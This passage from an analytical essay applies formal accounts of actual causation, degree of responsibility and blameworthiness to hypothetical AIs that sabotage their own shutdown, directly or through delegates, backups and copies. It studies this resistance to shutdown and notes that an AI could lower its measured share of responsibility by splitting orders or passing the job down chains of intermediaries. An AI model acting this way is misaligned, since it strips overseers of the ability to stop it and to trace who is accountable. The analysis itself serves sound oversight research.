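The effect was smaller when Sytsma, Livengood and Rose repeated the experiment. According to Halpern and Hitchcock, the professor scored 4.05 and the assistant 2.51, so subjects were close to neutral about the professor. When the story permitted both to take pens, the scores were 3.0 and 3.53. This supports giving the policy priority over the practice, which would make the AI that did not supervise its delegate a cause. But both people in the pen story acted, and people may not judge inaction by the same standard.

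Halpern and Hitchcock think people easily shift between the two senses of "normal" because one is often a guide to the other. They admit that this can do harm. Less than a hundred years ago, schools often made left-handed pupils write with their right hands, as though what most people did must be correct.

### The backup that idles for no reason

In the backup case, the witness for the AI's order was a world in which neither delegate 1 nor the backup acts, even though the backup's equation makes it act whenever delegate 1 fails.

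Halpern and Hitchcock discuss a story about two assassins that has the same structure. They rank the witness as more normal than what happened, because not poisoning people is both usual and right. On that ranking, the order is still a cause and verdict 2 holds. They concede that the ranking violates their assumption that variables typically follow their equations.

If we keep the assumption, the AI's order is not a cause, because the witness world and the actual world are incomparable in normality. The witness world is more normal in one respect, since the AI gives no order, and less normal in another, since the backup fails to do what it always does. This reading is natural when the backup is a scheduled script, which can't refuse on moral grounds and would idle only through a malfunction.

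The assumption helps, however, when the AI chooses between two saboteurs, because it removes the witness in which the AI picks delegate 2 and delegate 2 stays idle. To match ordinary judgment in both cases, the same witness has to count in the backup case but not in this one, and no single convention about idle agents can achieve that.

The model that records whether somebody posted a backup (B), with D2 = B AND NOT D1, might restore verdict 2. The updated definition lets us set B to 0, and the second agent then does nothing in the resulting witness because it has no reason to act. Every variable that depends on others follows its equation, and both I and B take more proper values than they actually did. The witness is therefore more normal than what happened, so the order is a cause again and verdict 2 holds.

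Under the modified definition, we cannot set B to 0 when testing the order alone, so the only witness still holds D2 at 0, with a backup posted and idle for no reason. The order is therefore not a cause by itself. Changing I and B together produces the acceptable witness, and neither change is enough alone, so the pair "the AI gave the order and somebody posted a backup" is a cause. The order is then part of a cause, and so is the posting of a backup that never did anything. Without the ranking, the modified definition made the order a cause but not the posting of the backup.

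Under the updated definition, adding B turns a non-cause into a cause. Halpern proves that normality prevents this, but his proof requires B = 0 to be abnormal, and it is not abnormal for no saboteur to be on standby. Halpern and Hitchcock conjecture that a suitable variable can always be constructed to make the equations typical, but warn that it may not correspond to anything real. Posting a backup at least leaves evidence, such as an entry in a job scheduler.

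### Routine acts as causes

The ranking separates the AI from the people who launched it, which none of the earlier definitions could do. Halpern and Hitchcock treat oxygen in a fire as a background condition because a world without oxygen is far less normal than ours. In a laboratory chamber that is usually empty of air, the oxygen could be a cause. Launching an AI system is likewise routine for a company that does it every day, so a world in which the operators leave it off is less normal than what happened, and the launch has no witness that counts.

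Unfortunately, creating a delegate is routine too. A coding agent that starts dozens of helpers an hour does nothing unusual or improper by starting one more, even if that one turns out to be a saboteur. Since C = 1 is typical, the world in which the AI creates no delegate is less normal than what happened, so its creation of the saboteur is not a cause. The faulty design is still a cause, because a sound design is more normal than a faulty one. If the AI wrote the design, it remains responsible through U. If it copied the design in good faith, the ranking excuses it because nothing it did counts as a cause. Under Verdict 5, such an AI does cause the failure but bears little blame for it.

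An anonymous referee raised this difficulty with Halpern and Hitchcock, objecting that on their account a typical event whose absence would be atypical could never be a cause. Halpern and Hitchcock reply that the equations already include everything the outcome depends on, and that they want actual causation to pick out only some of it.

### Whether the ranking assumes what it should explain

We ask whether an AI caused a failed shutdown partly to decide whether to hold it responsible. If the answer depends on whether the AI did its duty, the causal judgment seems to follow from the moral one. Halpern and Hitchcock expect critics to object that causation would then become subjective, socially constructed, value-laden, context-dependent and vague. In a review published by the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, Rosenberg and Glymour say that the discussion of normality in Halpern's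 book *Actual Causality* compromises the idea at the root of his definition of causation.

The reply is that "causation" can mean either the causal equations or actual causation, the judgment about what caused a particular outcome. The equations describe what would happen under each intervention, and they are as objective as other scientific claims. *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* (2013), a companion paper by Halpern and Hitchcock, calls them the objective core and grants that actual causation adds something subjective. On this view, selecting "the cause" of an accident is never a neutral description. The pen experiment suggests that people already take the rules into account when they say who caused what.

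*Cause and Norm* also argues that this is useful. A student who fails a test could have avoided failing if a lion had eaten the teacher, if gravity had suddenly weakened, or if she had drunk less the night before. Only the last is worth thinking about. Hitchcock and Knobe conclude that judgments of actual causation pick out good places to intervene, and that norms help people find them. For the idle parties, this favours verdict 4, because operators who want the next shutdown to work will do better to fix the supervisor than to recruit every agent on the network. *Combining Probabilistic, Causal, and Normative Reasoning in CP-logic* (Beckers and Vennekens, 2015) describes such accounts as part of a wider move away from one idealised definition towards more pragmatic ones.

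Even if norms are useful in causal judgment, that does not show that any particular ranking is right. Halpern concedes that a modeller can defeat any claim of causation by ranking the actual world as more normal than every witness for it. He expects outside standards to limit this, as with seat belts. If a belt falls short of the legal standard for strength and breaks, a court may find that it caused a death. If it meets the standard and breaks under extreme force, the court will point to the circumstances of the crash. A developer's lawyers and its critics could argue about an AI's supervision in the same way, provided that a standard for supervision existed before the accident.

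That condition creates a problem for our starting rule, which forbids an AI to cause a shutdown to fail. Halpern and Hitchcock point out that we can rank the professor's act as abnormal because the department had a policy about pens. If the policy had been "don't cause problems", we would have needed to know who caused the problem before we could say who broke the rule. A ban on causing failed shutdowns has the same defect, because we need a ranking of what is normal to apply the ban, and the ban can't supply that ranking. The developer has to state separately what the AI must do, such as revoke a delegate's access when the delegate goes near the switch.

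## Degrees of responsibility with one delegate or many

Even with a clear duty and an agreed definition, a causal verdict is only yes or no. An AI whose order settled the failure and an AI whose order was redundant can both count as causes. The normality ranking can place one cause above another, but it doesn't give a number. Halpern notes this gap in his forest-fire example. Under the updated definition, the lightning and the match are both causes, whether either was enough to start the fire or the fire needed both. He uses a separate measure for that difference, the degree of responsibility, which he and the computer scientist Hana Chockler proposed in 2004.

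### How many changes make an act decisive

Chockler and Halpern begin with an election that a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0. No single vote passes the but-for test. Under the original Halpern–Pearl definition every vote is a cause, yet each voter seems less responsible than in a 6–5 win. Their measure asks how much else would have to change before the voter's choice decided the result. Let k be the smallest number of other variables whose values must change, in a witness that passes the definition's tests, before the outcome depends on the act. Then:

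degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

If the act is not a cause, its degree of responsibility is 0. In the 11–0 election, five other voters must switch sides, making it 6–5, before one more switch would change the outcome. So k = 5, and each voter has degree 1/6. In a 6–5 election, k = 0 and each winning voter has degree 1. In a 1001–0 election, each voter has degree 1/501.

A but-for cause has degree 1 because the outcome depends on it without any other changes. In the creation case, the AI's creation of the delegate, the faulty design and the delegate's own act each have degree 1. This fits verdict 1, which allows two parties to bear full responsibility for one outcome. But if the model includes the operators' launch of the AI, the launch also has degree 1, so the measure doesn't distinguish the AI from the operators.

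In the willing-delegate case, where D = I OR O, the AI's order becomes decisive once we cancel the delegate's own decision. That is one change, so the order has degree 1/2, while the delegate's act, D = 1, keeps degree 1. Under Verdict 1, the AI should be fully responsible here, and its degree can fall even further short of that. If the delegate had two separate motives, O1 and O2, each enough by itself, then D = I OR O1 OR O2. We must now cancel both, and the AI's degree falls to 1/3. Each additional motive of this kind lowers the AI's degree, even though its order is the same.

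Under the original definition, the unused key has degree 1/3 when F = (E AND D1) OR D2, because its witness changes both D1 and D2. The updated and modified definitions give the 0 required by verdict 3, because neither counts the key as a cause. If the other agent acts only because delegate 1 declined (D2 = NOT D1), changing D1 is enough, and the key has degree 1/2 under the original and updated definitions, the same as a redundant order. Adding a variable K for the key turning in the lock returns the key's degree to 0.

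### What the number measures

Chockler and Halpern also suggest using their measure to gauge fault tolerance, which helps to explain these results. A system depends on any component with degree 1, so a designer who wants a robust system should make sure that no component has a high degree. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, gives an example from checking hardware designs. A specification requires that every request eventually receive a grant, and the system issues three grants after one request. Removing any one grant does no harm, so none of them matters by a simple but-for check. Each has degree 1/3, because the other two must be removed before it becomes essential.

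In a sabotage case, the degree of responsibility measures how robust the plot was. A degree of 1/2 for the AI's order means that the plot would have succeeded without the order, but not without both the order and one other element. This helps an engineer decide what to remove. It is less clearly a measure of how much an agent should answer for, because a careful saboteur builds in redundancy, which lowers the degree.

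Chockler and Halpern see this difficulty when they discuss law. Suppose two children's rocks hit a bottle worth $100 at the same moment, and either rock would have broken it. Each child has degree 1/2. But under a principle of American tort law that Chockler and Halpern quote, a defendant's responsibility does not shrink because another wrongdoer also caused the injury. Under a related doctrine, joint and several liability, the owner can recover the full $100 from whichever child can pay, rather than only $50 from each. On this view, an AI that gave a redundant order would be responsible for the whole failure, as in verdict 1. The degree of responsibility could still help a court decide how much each wrongdoer should ultimately pay.

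Each change also counts as one, whatever its size, and the result can depend on which changes the model permits. Halpern describes two companies that pollute a river. Company A dumps 100 kilograms, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. If it took 120 kilograms to kill them, both companies are but-for causes and have degree 1. If 50 was enough, each has degree 1/2 under the original and updated definitions. If it took 80, A has degree 1, and B's degree depends on what else A could have dumped. If A could only have dumped 100 kilograms or nothing, B never makes a difference and has degree 0. If A could have dumped, say, 50, that one change makes B decisive, and B has degree 1/2. A weak delegate working beside a strong one is in B's position, and its degree depends on what the strong one could have contributed but didn't.

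### Counting what changed or everything held fixed

The backup case shows that the formula is ambiguous about what k counts. The witness for the AI's order holds D2 at 0, so the backup stays idle, as it actually did. If k counts only the variables whose values the witness changes, then k = 0 and the order has degree 1. If k counts every variable the witness holds fixed, then k = 1 and the order has degree 1/2.

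Chockler and Halpern's formal definition counts the changes needed to make an event decisive, but they are not entirely consistent about the result. In their introduction, they give Suzy degree 1/2 for breaking the bottle while Billy's rock was on its way. In their later analysis, she gets 1/2 only in a crude model that ignores whose rock hit the bottle, and 1 in the better model. They add that one might forbid the witness in which Billy throws accurately and still misses. Suzy's degree then returns to 1/2, because the only way left to make her throw decisive is to suppose that Billy never threw.

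Under the same prohibition, the AI's order has no witness in the backup case as first written, so its degree of responsibility is 0. If the model includes a variable B for whether somebody posted the backup, the witness sets B to 0 and the order has degree 1/2.

Later papers differ in which variables they count. *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues, 2014) applies the measure to the updated definition and still counts only changed variables. Chockler's 2016 survey also uses the updated definition, but sets k to the size of the smallest witness, which includes variables held at their actual values.

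The modified definition needs a further adjustment, because its causes can contain several events and its witnesses never change anything. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, credit Halpern's 2016 book *Actual Causality* with extending the measure to the updated and modified definitions, and they state a version that works with any definition of cause. For a single event, it amounts to this:

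degree of responsibility = 1/(number of events in the cause + number of variables held fixed)

where we choose the cause and witness that make the degree largest. In the willing-delegate case the cause is the pair "I = 1 and O = 1" with nothing held fixed, so the order has degree 1/2. In the backup case the cause is I = 1 alone with D2 held fixed, which again gives 1/2.

| The AI's act | Original, counting changes | Updated, counting changes | Updated, counting the whole witness | Modified |
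|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creates the saboteur | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Orders a willing delegate | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Gives the order, with a backup waiting | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Hands over an unused key; the other agent is independent | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hands over an unused key; the other agent watches delegate 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Chooses between two saboteurs (D1 and D2 in the model) | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

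Verdict 2, that a waiting backup does not lessen the AI's responsibility, holds only if we count changes. But counting changes also gives degree 1 to an AI that merely picked one of two equally effective saboteurs (bottom row), which is more than the redundant order receives. Counting the whole witness halves the degree in both the backup case and the saboteur choice, so neither rule distinguishes the two.

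No column matches all the verdicts. The updated definition with a count of changes comes closest, but it halves the responsibility of an AI that orders a willing delegate, and it holds an AI responsible for a key that nobody turned when the other agent was watching.

### Several parties that could have intervened

If a party could have stopped the delegate alone, its inaction is a but-for cause, so its degree of responsibility is 1 no matter how many others could also have done so. The exception is a party with no duty to act, which the normality ranking may remove first.

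Now suppose that two supervisors must act together, as when revoking a credential takes two approvals:

D = T AND NOT (R1 AND R2)

F = D

Neither supervisor acts. Setting R1 to 1 changes nothing while R2 stays at 0, so R1 becomes decisive only if we also change R2 to 1. Each supervisor therefore has degree of responsibility 1/2. If revoking the credential takes m approvals and nobody approves, each supervisor has degree 1/m, no matter how many others could have approved.

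It makes sense that a supervisor who could have stopped the sabotage alone has a higher degree of responsibility than one who needed a colleague, since it had more power over the outcome. But the degree also depends on what the colleague did. Under a two-approval rule, if supervisor 1 approves and supervisor 2 does not, supervisor 2's inaction becomes a but-for cause and its degree rises from 1/2 to 1, even though it did nothing different and perhaps could not have known that its colleague had acted. A developer who wants supervising AIs to take their duty seriously has a reason to require only one approval, since requiring two makes each supervisor look half as responsible when both are idle.

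### Splitting one decision into two

An AI can lower its score by dividing its conduct into separate acts. Let it instruct two delegates, each of which could disable the switch alone:

D1 = I1

D2 = I2

F = D1 OR D2

Neither instruction is a but-for cause of the failed shutdown, but each becomes one once we cancel the other, so each has degree of responsibility 1/2. If the AI instead makes one decision G to use both delegates, then D1 = G and D2 = G. Setting G to 0 makes the shutdown work, so the decision has degree 1. Few people would accept that an AI halves its responsibility by sending two messages instead of one broadcast.

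The remedy is to score agents and not acts. According to Triantafyllou and colleagues, an earlier paper by Alechina, Halpern and Logan on failures of team plans had already made that move. In Triantafyllou and colleagues' version, m is the number of the agent's own actions in a cause, and the agent's degree is the largest available value of

m/(number of actions in the cause + number of actions held fixed)

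Under the modified definition, the two instructions together form a cause. Both belong to the AI, so m = 2 and its degree of responsibility is 2/2 = 1, which means splitting the order does not lower it. Each delegate's degree is 1/2.

The repair applies only within a single agent. If two copies of the same model each instruct one delegate, each copy has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, as two unrelated agents would. A developer that runs many copies would have to decide whether to treat them as one party before applying the formula.

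### Nine delegates at once

In the nine-delegate case, the AI creates nine delegates with one decision, G = 1, and every one of them disables the switch:

D1 = G, D2 = G, …, D9 = G

F = D1 OR D2 OR … OR D9

Setting G to 0 leaves no delegates and F = 0, so the AI has degree of responsibility 1. Delegate 1 is decisive only if the other eight leave the switch alone. This takes eight changes, so each delegate has degree 1/9. The modified definition gives the same result for a different reason, which is that the nine acts together form one cause with nothing held fixed.

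By these numbers, the AI bears most of the responsibility, which fits the story. It is more doubtful that each delegate deserves as little as 1/9. With 900 delegates, each one's degree would be 1/900, although each would have done exactly what a lone saboteur with degree 1 does. The tort principle about fellow wrongdoers also applies here.

Under the original and updated definitions, the figure of 1/9 also holds only if we rule out a shorter route. We can change G to 0, so that the other eight delegates do not exist, and then set D1 directly. The shutdown fails if D1 = 1 and works if D1 = 0. With D1 = 1, it still fails if we restore any of the other variables to their actual values, because D1 = 1 alone is enough for failure. We changed only G to set up this test, so delegate 1 has degree 1/2, and would even with 900 delegates.

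That witness describes a delegate that disables the switch even though nobody created it. Halpern and Pearl's 2001 refinement, which limits witnesses to "allowable" settings, would exclude it and return the degree to 1/9. The exclusion is better justified here than in the backup case, because a delegate can't act without existing, whereas a backup that idles for no reason is only unlikely. A modeller can therefore forbid the impossible witness and keep the unlikely one, which preserves 1/9 here and degree 1 for an order with a backup waiting. The modified definition avoids the shorter route without any added restriction, because it never lets us hold G at a value that G did not have.

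### Dividing one failure into shares

Degrees of responsibility need not add up to 1. In the creation case the AI and the delegate have 1 each, and in the nine-delegate case the ten parties' degrees add up to 2. For some purposes, such as dividing the cost of repairs, we want shares of a fixed total. Triantafyllou and colleagues note that researchers often use tools from cooperative game theory for this, and they cite Friedenberg and Halpern's *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019), which extends blameworthiness to agents that could have cooperated to avoid an outcome. The Shapley value is one of these game-theoretic tools.

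The Shapley value divides what a group can achieve among its members according to what each one adds. Here the achievement is a working shutdown. For any group S of the parties, let v(S) = 1 if the members of S could have made the shutdown work by acting differently while everyone else behaved as they did, and v(S) = 0 otherwise. Now imagine the parties joining the group one at a time, in a random order. At some point the group becomes able to save the shutdown, and the party whose arrival made the difference gets the credit, or here the responsibility. A party's share is the fraction of all possible orders in which this happens. For n parties, the formula is:

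share of i = sum over every group S without i of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)!/n!] × [v(S and i together) − v(S)]

where |S| is the number of members in S. The factor in the first bracket is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i.

In the nine-delegate case there are ten parties. The AI can save the shutdown alone by creating nobody. Without the AI, all nine delegates must refrain. If the nine delegates can agree to refrain at no cost, the shares work out as follows:

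- The AI makes the difference unless all nine delegates arrive before it. The chance that it arrives last is 1/10, so its share is 9/10.
- A given delegate makes the difference only if the AI arrives last and that delegate arrives just before it. The probability is 1/10 × 1/9 = 1/90, so its share is 1/90.

The shares add up to 9/10 + 9 × 1/90 = 1. They depend on the assumption that the delegates can agree freely. If the delegates had no means of coordinating, the nine together could not have refrained either, so v(S) would be 1 only for groups that include the AI. The AI's share would then be 1 and each delegate's would be 0.

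With one AI and one delegate, the result is less satisfying because two different cases get the same split. In the creation case, either party can save the shutdown alone, so whichever arrives first makes the difference, and each gets 1/2. If the AI and the delegate disable the switch independently and either act would have been enough, neither can save the shutdown alone, so whichever arrives second makes the difference, and each again gets 1/2.

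| Situation | Degree: AI | Degree: each delegate | Share: AI | Share: each delegate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI disables the switch itself | 1 | – | 1 | – |
| The AI creates one delegate, which disables it | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| The AI and one delegate each disable it independently | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| The AI creates nine delegates, which all disable it | 1 | 1/9 | 9/10 | 1/90 |

The Shapley value is the same in the two middle rows, although the degree of responsibility was meant to capture the difference between them. This is because the shares must total 1, so two parties in the same position each get half.

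In the top two rows, an AI that disables its own off switch has a share of 1, and an AI that has a delegate do it has a share of 1/2. Longer chains reduce the share further. If the delegate creates another delegate to do the work, three parties could each have stopped the failure, and each gets 1/3. Adding the operators who launched the AI makes it 1/4. An AI could therefore reduce its share by passing the job down a long line of intermediaries. This contradicts verdict 1 more seriously than anything in the degree of responsibility, which stays at 1 for the AI however long the chain is.

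The shares also depend on who counts as a party. If the delegate is a script, it is natural to leave it out and give the AI the whole share. If the delegate is an agent that weighs its options, it gets half. The but-for test did not distinguish between scripts and agents, but assigning shares requires that distinction.

Operators dividing a repair bill might still find the shares useful if they first settle which parties can pay. The degree of responsibility is the better guide for judging whether an AI evaded a rule by delegating.

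### Orders given over time

All these models treat each agent as acting once, but a delegate usually acts many times and reacts to what it has seen. Triantafyllou and colleagues study this with a standard model in which several agents act in rounds, each seeing only part of the situation. They translate the rounds into causal equations and record, for every action, the agent's "information state", which is the information the agent had when it chose.

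One of their examples has an assassin who can poison a victim's water at two moments and always does so unless the water is already poisoned. The assassin poisons it at the first moment and leaves it alone at the second. In an off-switch version, an AI can send a sabotage command at eleven or at noon, and it sends one at noon only if it has not already done so. It sends one at eleven. To save the shutdown, we must cancel that command and also keep the AI from sending one at noon. By the plain but-for test, then, the cause is "the AI sent a command at eleven and sent none at noon". This is an odd accusation because it includes not sending a command.

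Triantafyllou and colleagues propose that an action can be part of a cause only if the agent would have had the same information in the altered world. The AI stayed quiet at noon because it had already sent the command at eleven. In the altered world it has not sent the command, so its information at noon is different. We therefore hold its silence fixed as a condition, and only the command is a cause.

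The AI's degree of responsibility is nevertheless 1/2, because the formula counts the silence at noon among the things held fixed. If the AI had been less persistent, with no plan to try again, its degree would have been 1. An agent could lower its score by becoming more determined to succeed. Triantafyllou and colleagues remove this advantage by leaving the agent's own actions out of the count of things held fixed, which gives the AI degree 1 in both cases. (Chockler and Halpern's original rule also gives 1, since the AI's silence at noon did not change.)

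The correction covers only the agent's own later actions. If the AI disables the switch itself and assigns a delegate to try again if it fails, the delegate's inaction still counts under the modified definition, and the AI's degree of responsibility is again 1/2. An AI that works through others is more likely to use this arrangement.

Their other requirement deals with an agent that had no real influence. Suppose an AI can guard one of two cables, and the shutdown needs both. A saboteur sees which cable the AI is guarding and cuts the other. Under the modified definition, guarding cable 1 is a cause of the failure, because if we hold fixed that the saboteur cut cable 2, guarding cable 2 would have saved the shutdown. But if the AI had guarded cable 2, the saboteur would have cut cable 1 instead. Triantafyllou and colleagues require that the cause and the facts held fixed contain nothing superfluous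 between them. The saboteur's choice is a cause by itself, so adding the AI's choice of cable is superfluous, and the AI's choice does not count as a cause. The choice between two saboteurs still counts, because delegate 2's idleness is not a cause by itself.

Triantafyllou and colleagues also change how the measure combines several causes. Chockler and Halpern's formula uses only the cause that gives the agent its highest score. Triantafyllou and colleagues average over all causes and witnesses, with adjustable weights, so an agent that could have changed the outcome in many ways can bear more responsibility than one that could have changed it in only one way.

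They tested these ideas on a card game in which two teams of two players bid for prizes. One team's players were the agents under study, and every player followed a fixed rule for choosing cards. For each deck size from four to eight, the researchers took 50 games that the agents' team failed to win and asked which of the agents' bids caused the result. With a six-card deck, the two agents make 12 bids in total. In at least half of the six-card games, the modified definition included two or more bids in causes where they did not belong under the information requirement, and the but-for test included three or more.

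Correcting such errors could change the agents' degrees of responsibility by 50% to 112% in total, depending on the scoring method. These are the largest changes in any game, not typical ones. Chockler and Halpern's formula was the measure most sensitive to the information requirement, but enforcing the other requirement, by removing causes that were too large, changed its results in only one game out of 250.

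In one worked example, the choice of method changed how responsibility was divided between two agents, even though the facts were clear. In a five-card game, every player matched the prize in every round and the game ended 0–0. There were 19 combinations of cause and witness in which the agents would have won. As the researchers took more of this information into account, responsibility shifted from the first agent to the second, partly because the second could have won with any of three opening bids and the first with only two.

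The game differs from delegation because the teammates are equals, and neither creates or instructs the other. The researchers also knew every player's rule exactly, whereas nobody could say with the same confidence what a delegate built on a language model would have done after a different order. Triantafyllou and colleagues warn that different causal models can fit the same behaviour but imply different accounts of what would have happened otherwise.

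### The cost of computing a degree

A few lines of arithmetic are enough for models as small as ours, but the general problem is hard. Halpern proves that deciding whether a single event is a cause under the modified definition is NP-complete, so a proposed witness is quick to check but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. Finding a degree of responsibility adds a further search, for the smallest witness. Under the original definition with yes-or-no variables, a program could find the degree by putting a few questions to a solver for NP problems. The number of questions grows only with the logarithm of the model's size, but each one is hard. Aleksandrowicz and colleagues prove that the questions belong to an even harder class under the updated definition, because a witness must still work under every partial version of its changes. Chockler calls the full computation intractable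 for all but very small systems, but reports that it becomes manageable if the program looks only for causes above a threshold degree. With a threshold of 1/3, an auditor of a large swarm would find the AI that created nine saboteurs but none of the saboteurs.

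## Blame when the AI is unsure what the delegate will do

To calculate the degree of responsibility, we assume that we know what happened. An AI that creates a saboteur has degree 1 whether it studied the design for a week or never opened the file. Under verdict 5, sabotage that nobody could foresee should carry little blame, so a measure of blame has to use what the AI believed before it acted.

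One model is enough to compare the main proposals. An AI creates a delegate (C), whose design may dispose it to sabotage (U), and another agent, unconnected with the AI, may also disable the switch (O):

F = (C AND U) OR O

The AI does not know U or O when it decides. It gives probability p to U = 1 and, independently, probability q to O = 1. The examples below use p = 0.2 and q = 0.5, which no operator would tolerate but which keep the arithmetic easy to follow. Once the AI has created the delegate, there are four possibilities:

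| U | O | Probability | In the example | F | The AI's degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | p(1 − q) | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | pq | 0.1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | (1 − p)q | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | (1 − p)(1 − q) | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

If only the delegate sabotages the switch, creating the delegate is a but-for cause of the failure. If both agents sabotage it, creating the delegate becomes decisive only after we cancel O, so its degree of responsibility is 1/2. If the delegate is harmless, creating it contributes nothing to the failure.

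### Expected responsibility

Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame as the expected degree of responsibility. We multiply the degree in each situation by the probability that the agent gave that situation before acting, and add the results:

degree of blame = p(1 − q) × 1 + pq × 1/2 = p(1 − q/2)

In the example this is 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15.

Chockler and Halpern illustrate the difference between responsibility and blame with a firing squad of ten marksmen. One rifle holds a live bullet, and nobody knows which. The marksman with the bullet has degree of responsibility 1 for the death and the other nine have 0, but each of the ten has degree of blame 1/10. The same would hold for ten AIs that each build a delegate from a different design, knowing that exactly one of the designs is faulty but not which one. A marksman who has the live bullet but is certain he doesn't has responsibility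 1 and blame 0.

The formula depends on two modelling choices, the first of which is to treat U as part of the background. If U is instead a variable that a witness may change, the original Halpern–Pearl definition counts creating a harmless delegate as a cause whenever the other agent acts, just as it did with the unused key. The degree of responsibility in the third row is then 1/3, and blame rises from 0.15 to about 0.28. Nearly half of the AI's blame would then come from situations in which its delegate did nothing, so it is better to leave U in the background or use a later definition.

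The model also assumes that both agents act at the same moment. If the other agent cuts the wire first, the delegate has nothing left to disable, so the AI's creation of the delegate is not a cause and blame falls to p(1 − q) = 0.10. If the delegate acts first, the AI's degree of responsibility, measured by counting changes, is 1, and blame rises to p = 0.20. If the AI thinks all three timings are equally likely, its degree of blame is again 0.15. Chockler and Halpern do a similar calculation for Suzy, who throws a rock at a bottle and gives equal probability to four situations: the bottle is already broken, her rock and Billy's hit together, hers hits first, or Billy doesn't throw. Her degree of blame is (0 + 1/2 + 1 + 1)/4 = 5/8.

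### How much the act raised the risk

In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) drop the degree of responsibility and compare probabilities directly. For an act and an alternative, let δ be how much more likely the outcome was under the act than under the alternative, or 0 if it was no more likely. The degree of blameworthiness is δ, reduced if the alternative was costly. If there are several alternatives, the highest figure is used.

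Leave costs aside for now. Without the delegate, the shutdown fails with probability q. With it, the shutdown works only if both agents turn out harmless, so it fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q). The difference is:

δ = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q) − q = p(1 − q)

In the example, the delegate raises the probability of failure from 0.5 to 0.6, so blameworthiness is 0.10. Blame was 0.15 because it also includes, at half weight, the situation in which both agents sabotage the switch. Blameworthiness excludes that situation because the shutdown would have failed anyway.

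"Blame" and "blameworthiness" are easy to confuse. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit that others might say "responsible" where they say "blameworthy", and they attribute this to English having few words for many related notions. Here "blame" always means the expected degree of responsibility, and "blameworthiness" means the increase in risk.

Because q is the AI's belief about the other agent, a backup lowers the AI's blameworthiness only if the AI knows about it. If an AI gives an order that its delegate is certain to obey, and thinks that without the order a second saboteur would act with probability q, its blameworthiness is 1 − q. So the measure satisfies verdict 2, that a waiting backup makes no difference, only when the AI does not know about the backup.

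The assumption that U and O are independent also matters. If the other agent is a copy of the delegate, either both have the fault or neither does, so O always equals U. The shutdown then fails exactly when U = 1, whether or not the AI creates its own delegate. The AI's blameworthiness is therefore 0, even though it thought sabotage by the other agent only 20% likely, but its degree of blame is p/2 = 0.10. In a network full of copies of one model, an AI that adds one more would have a blameworthiness of 0 for doing so.

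Scoring acts one at a time can also hide risks that add up. Suppose a coding agent starts 1,000 helpers, each with an independent 0.001 chance of being a saboteur, and nobody else threatens the switch. Each creation then has blameworthiness of at most 0.001, but the decision to start all of them without checks has blameworthiness of about 0.63 (1 − 0.999^1,000). Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, restrict each agent to one action and leave sequences of actions to later work, so the modeller has to decide whether to score each creation or the overall decision.

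### Causing the failure as well as risking it

Braham and Van Hees hold someone responsible for an outcome only if that person chose autonomously, contributed causally, and had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise. They make the last condition precise using the "avoidance potential" of an act. Beckers translates this condition into causal models by requiring that the agent believed some alternative act was less likely to cause the outcome.

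In the model, creating the delegate causes the failure whenever U = 1, which has probability p, and not creating it never does. The AI therefore meets the condition whenever p is above 0. Because the condition is either met or not, an AI that puts p at one in a million meets it just as one that is nearly certain does.

The fit with delegates is also imperfect because Braham and Van Hees assume, for simplicity, that everyone knows what follows from each combination of choices and is unsure only about what the others will choose. This assumption covers q, but it covers p only if the delegate's disposition to sabotage counts as its own choice, which is plausible for an agent that weighs its options but not for a bug in a script.

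Beckers agrees that the probability of causing an outcome matters but denies that it should come first. In his counterexample, two assassins each control one switch, and a bomb explodes if either switch is on. The wiring runs through three detonators:

- Detonator 1 works if only switch 1 is on.
- Detonator 2 works if only switch 2 is on.
- Detonator 3 works whenever switch 1 is on.

The second assassin thinks it 60% likely that his colleague will turn on switch 1. If he turns on switch 2, the bomb is certain to explode, but he causes the explosion only if his colleague does nothing, which has probability 0.4. If he leaves switch 2 off, the bomb explodes with probability 0.6, and if it does, his inaction counts as a cause because it lets detonator 1 work alongside detonator 3. An assassin who wanted to minimise his chance of causing the explosion would therefore turn on switch 2, which guarantees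 it. Beckers concludes that making the outcome more likely is more serious than being more likely to cause it.

His definition puts the two considerations in that order. An agent is responsible for an outcome if its act was a CNESS cause of it (the test that compares the routes by which an act and its alternative lead to the outcome), and if the agent believed that some alternative had one of these advantages:

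- It made the outcome less likely.
- It left the outcome equally likely but made the agent less likely to cause it.

For the degree, he compares the act with the alternative that makes the outcome least likely, using the probability of causing the outcome to break ties. He then adds the two differences in probability, with a weight α on the second:

degree = [increase in the probability of the outcome] + α × [increase in the probability of causing it]

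The second difference counts as 0 if it is negative. The safest alternative here is to create no delegate, so the degree is 0 if the AI did not cause the failure and p(1 − q) + αp if it did, which is 0.10 + 0.2α in the example. Beckers assigns α no value. For an AI that caused the failure, the degree equals its blameworthiness before costs if α = 0, and its degree of blame if α = q/2, since p(1 − q) + pq/2 = p(1 − q/2). The degree can also exceed 1, since an AI that knowingly creates a saboteur when there is no other threat has degree 1 + α.

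| With p = 0.2 | q = 0 | q = 0.5 | q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree of blame | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Blameworthiness, before costs | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Beckers's degree, if the AI caused the failure | 0.20 + 0.2α | 0.10 + 0.2α | 0.2α |

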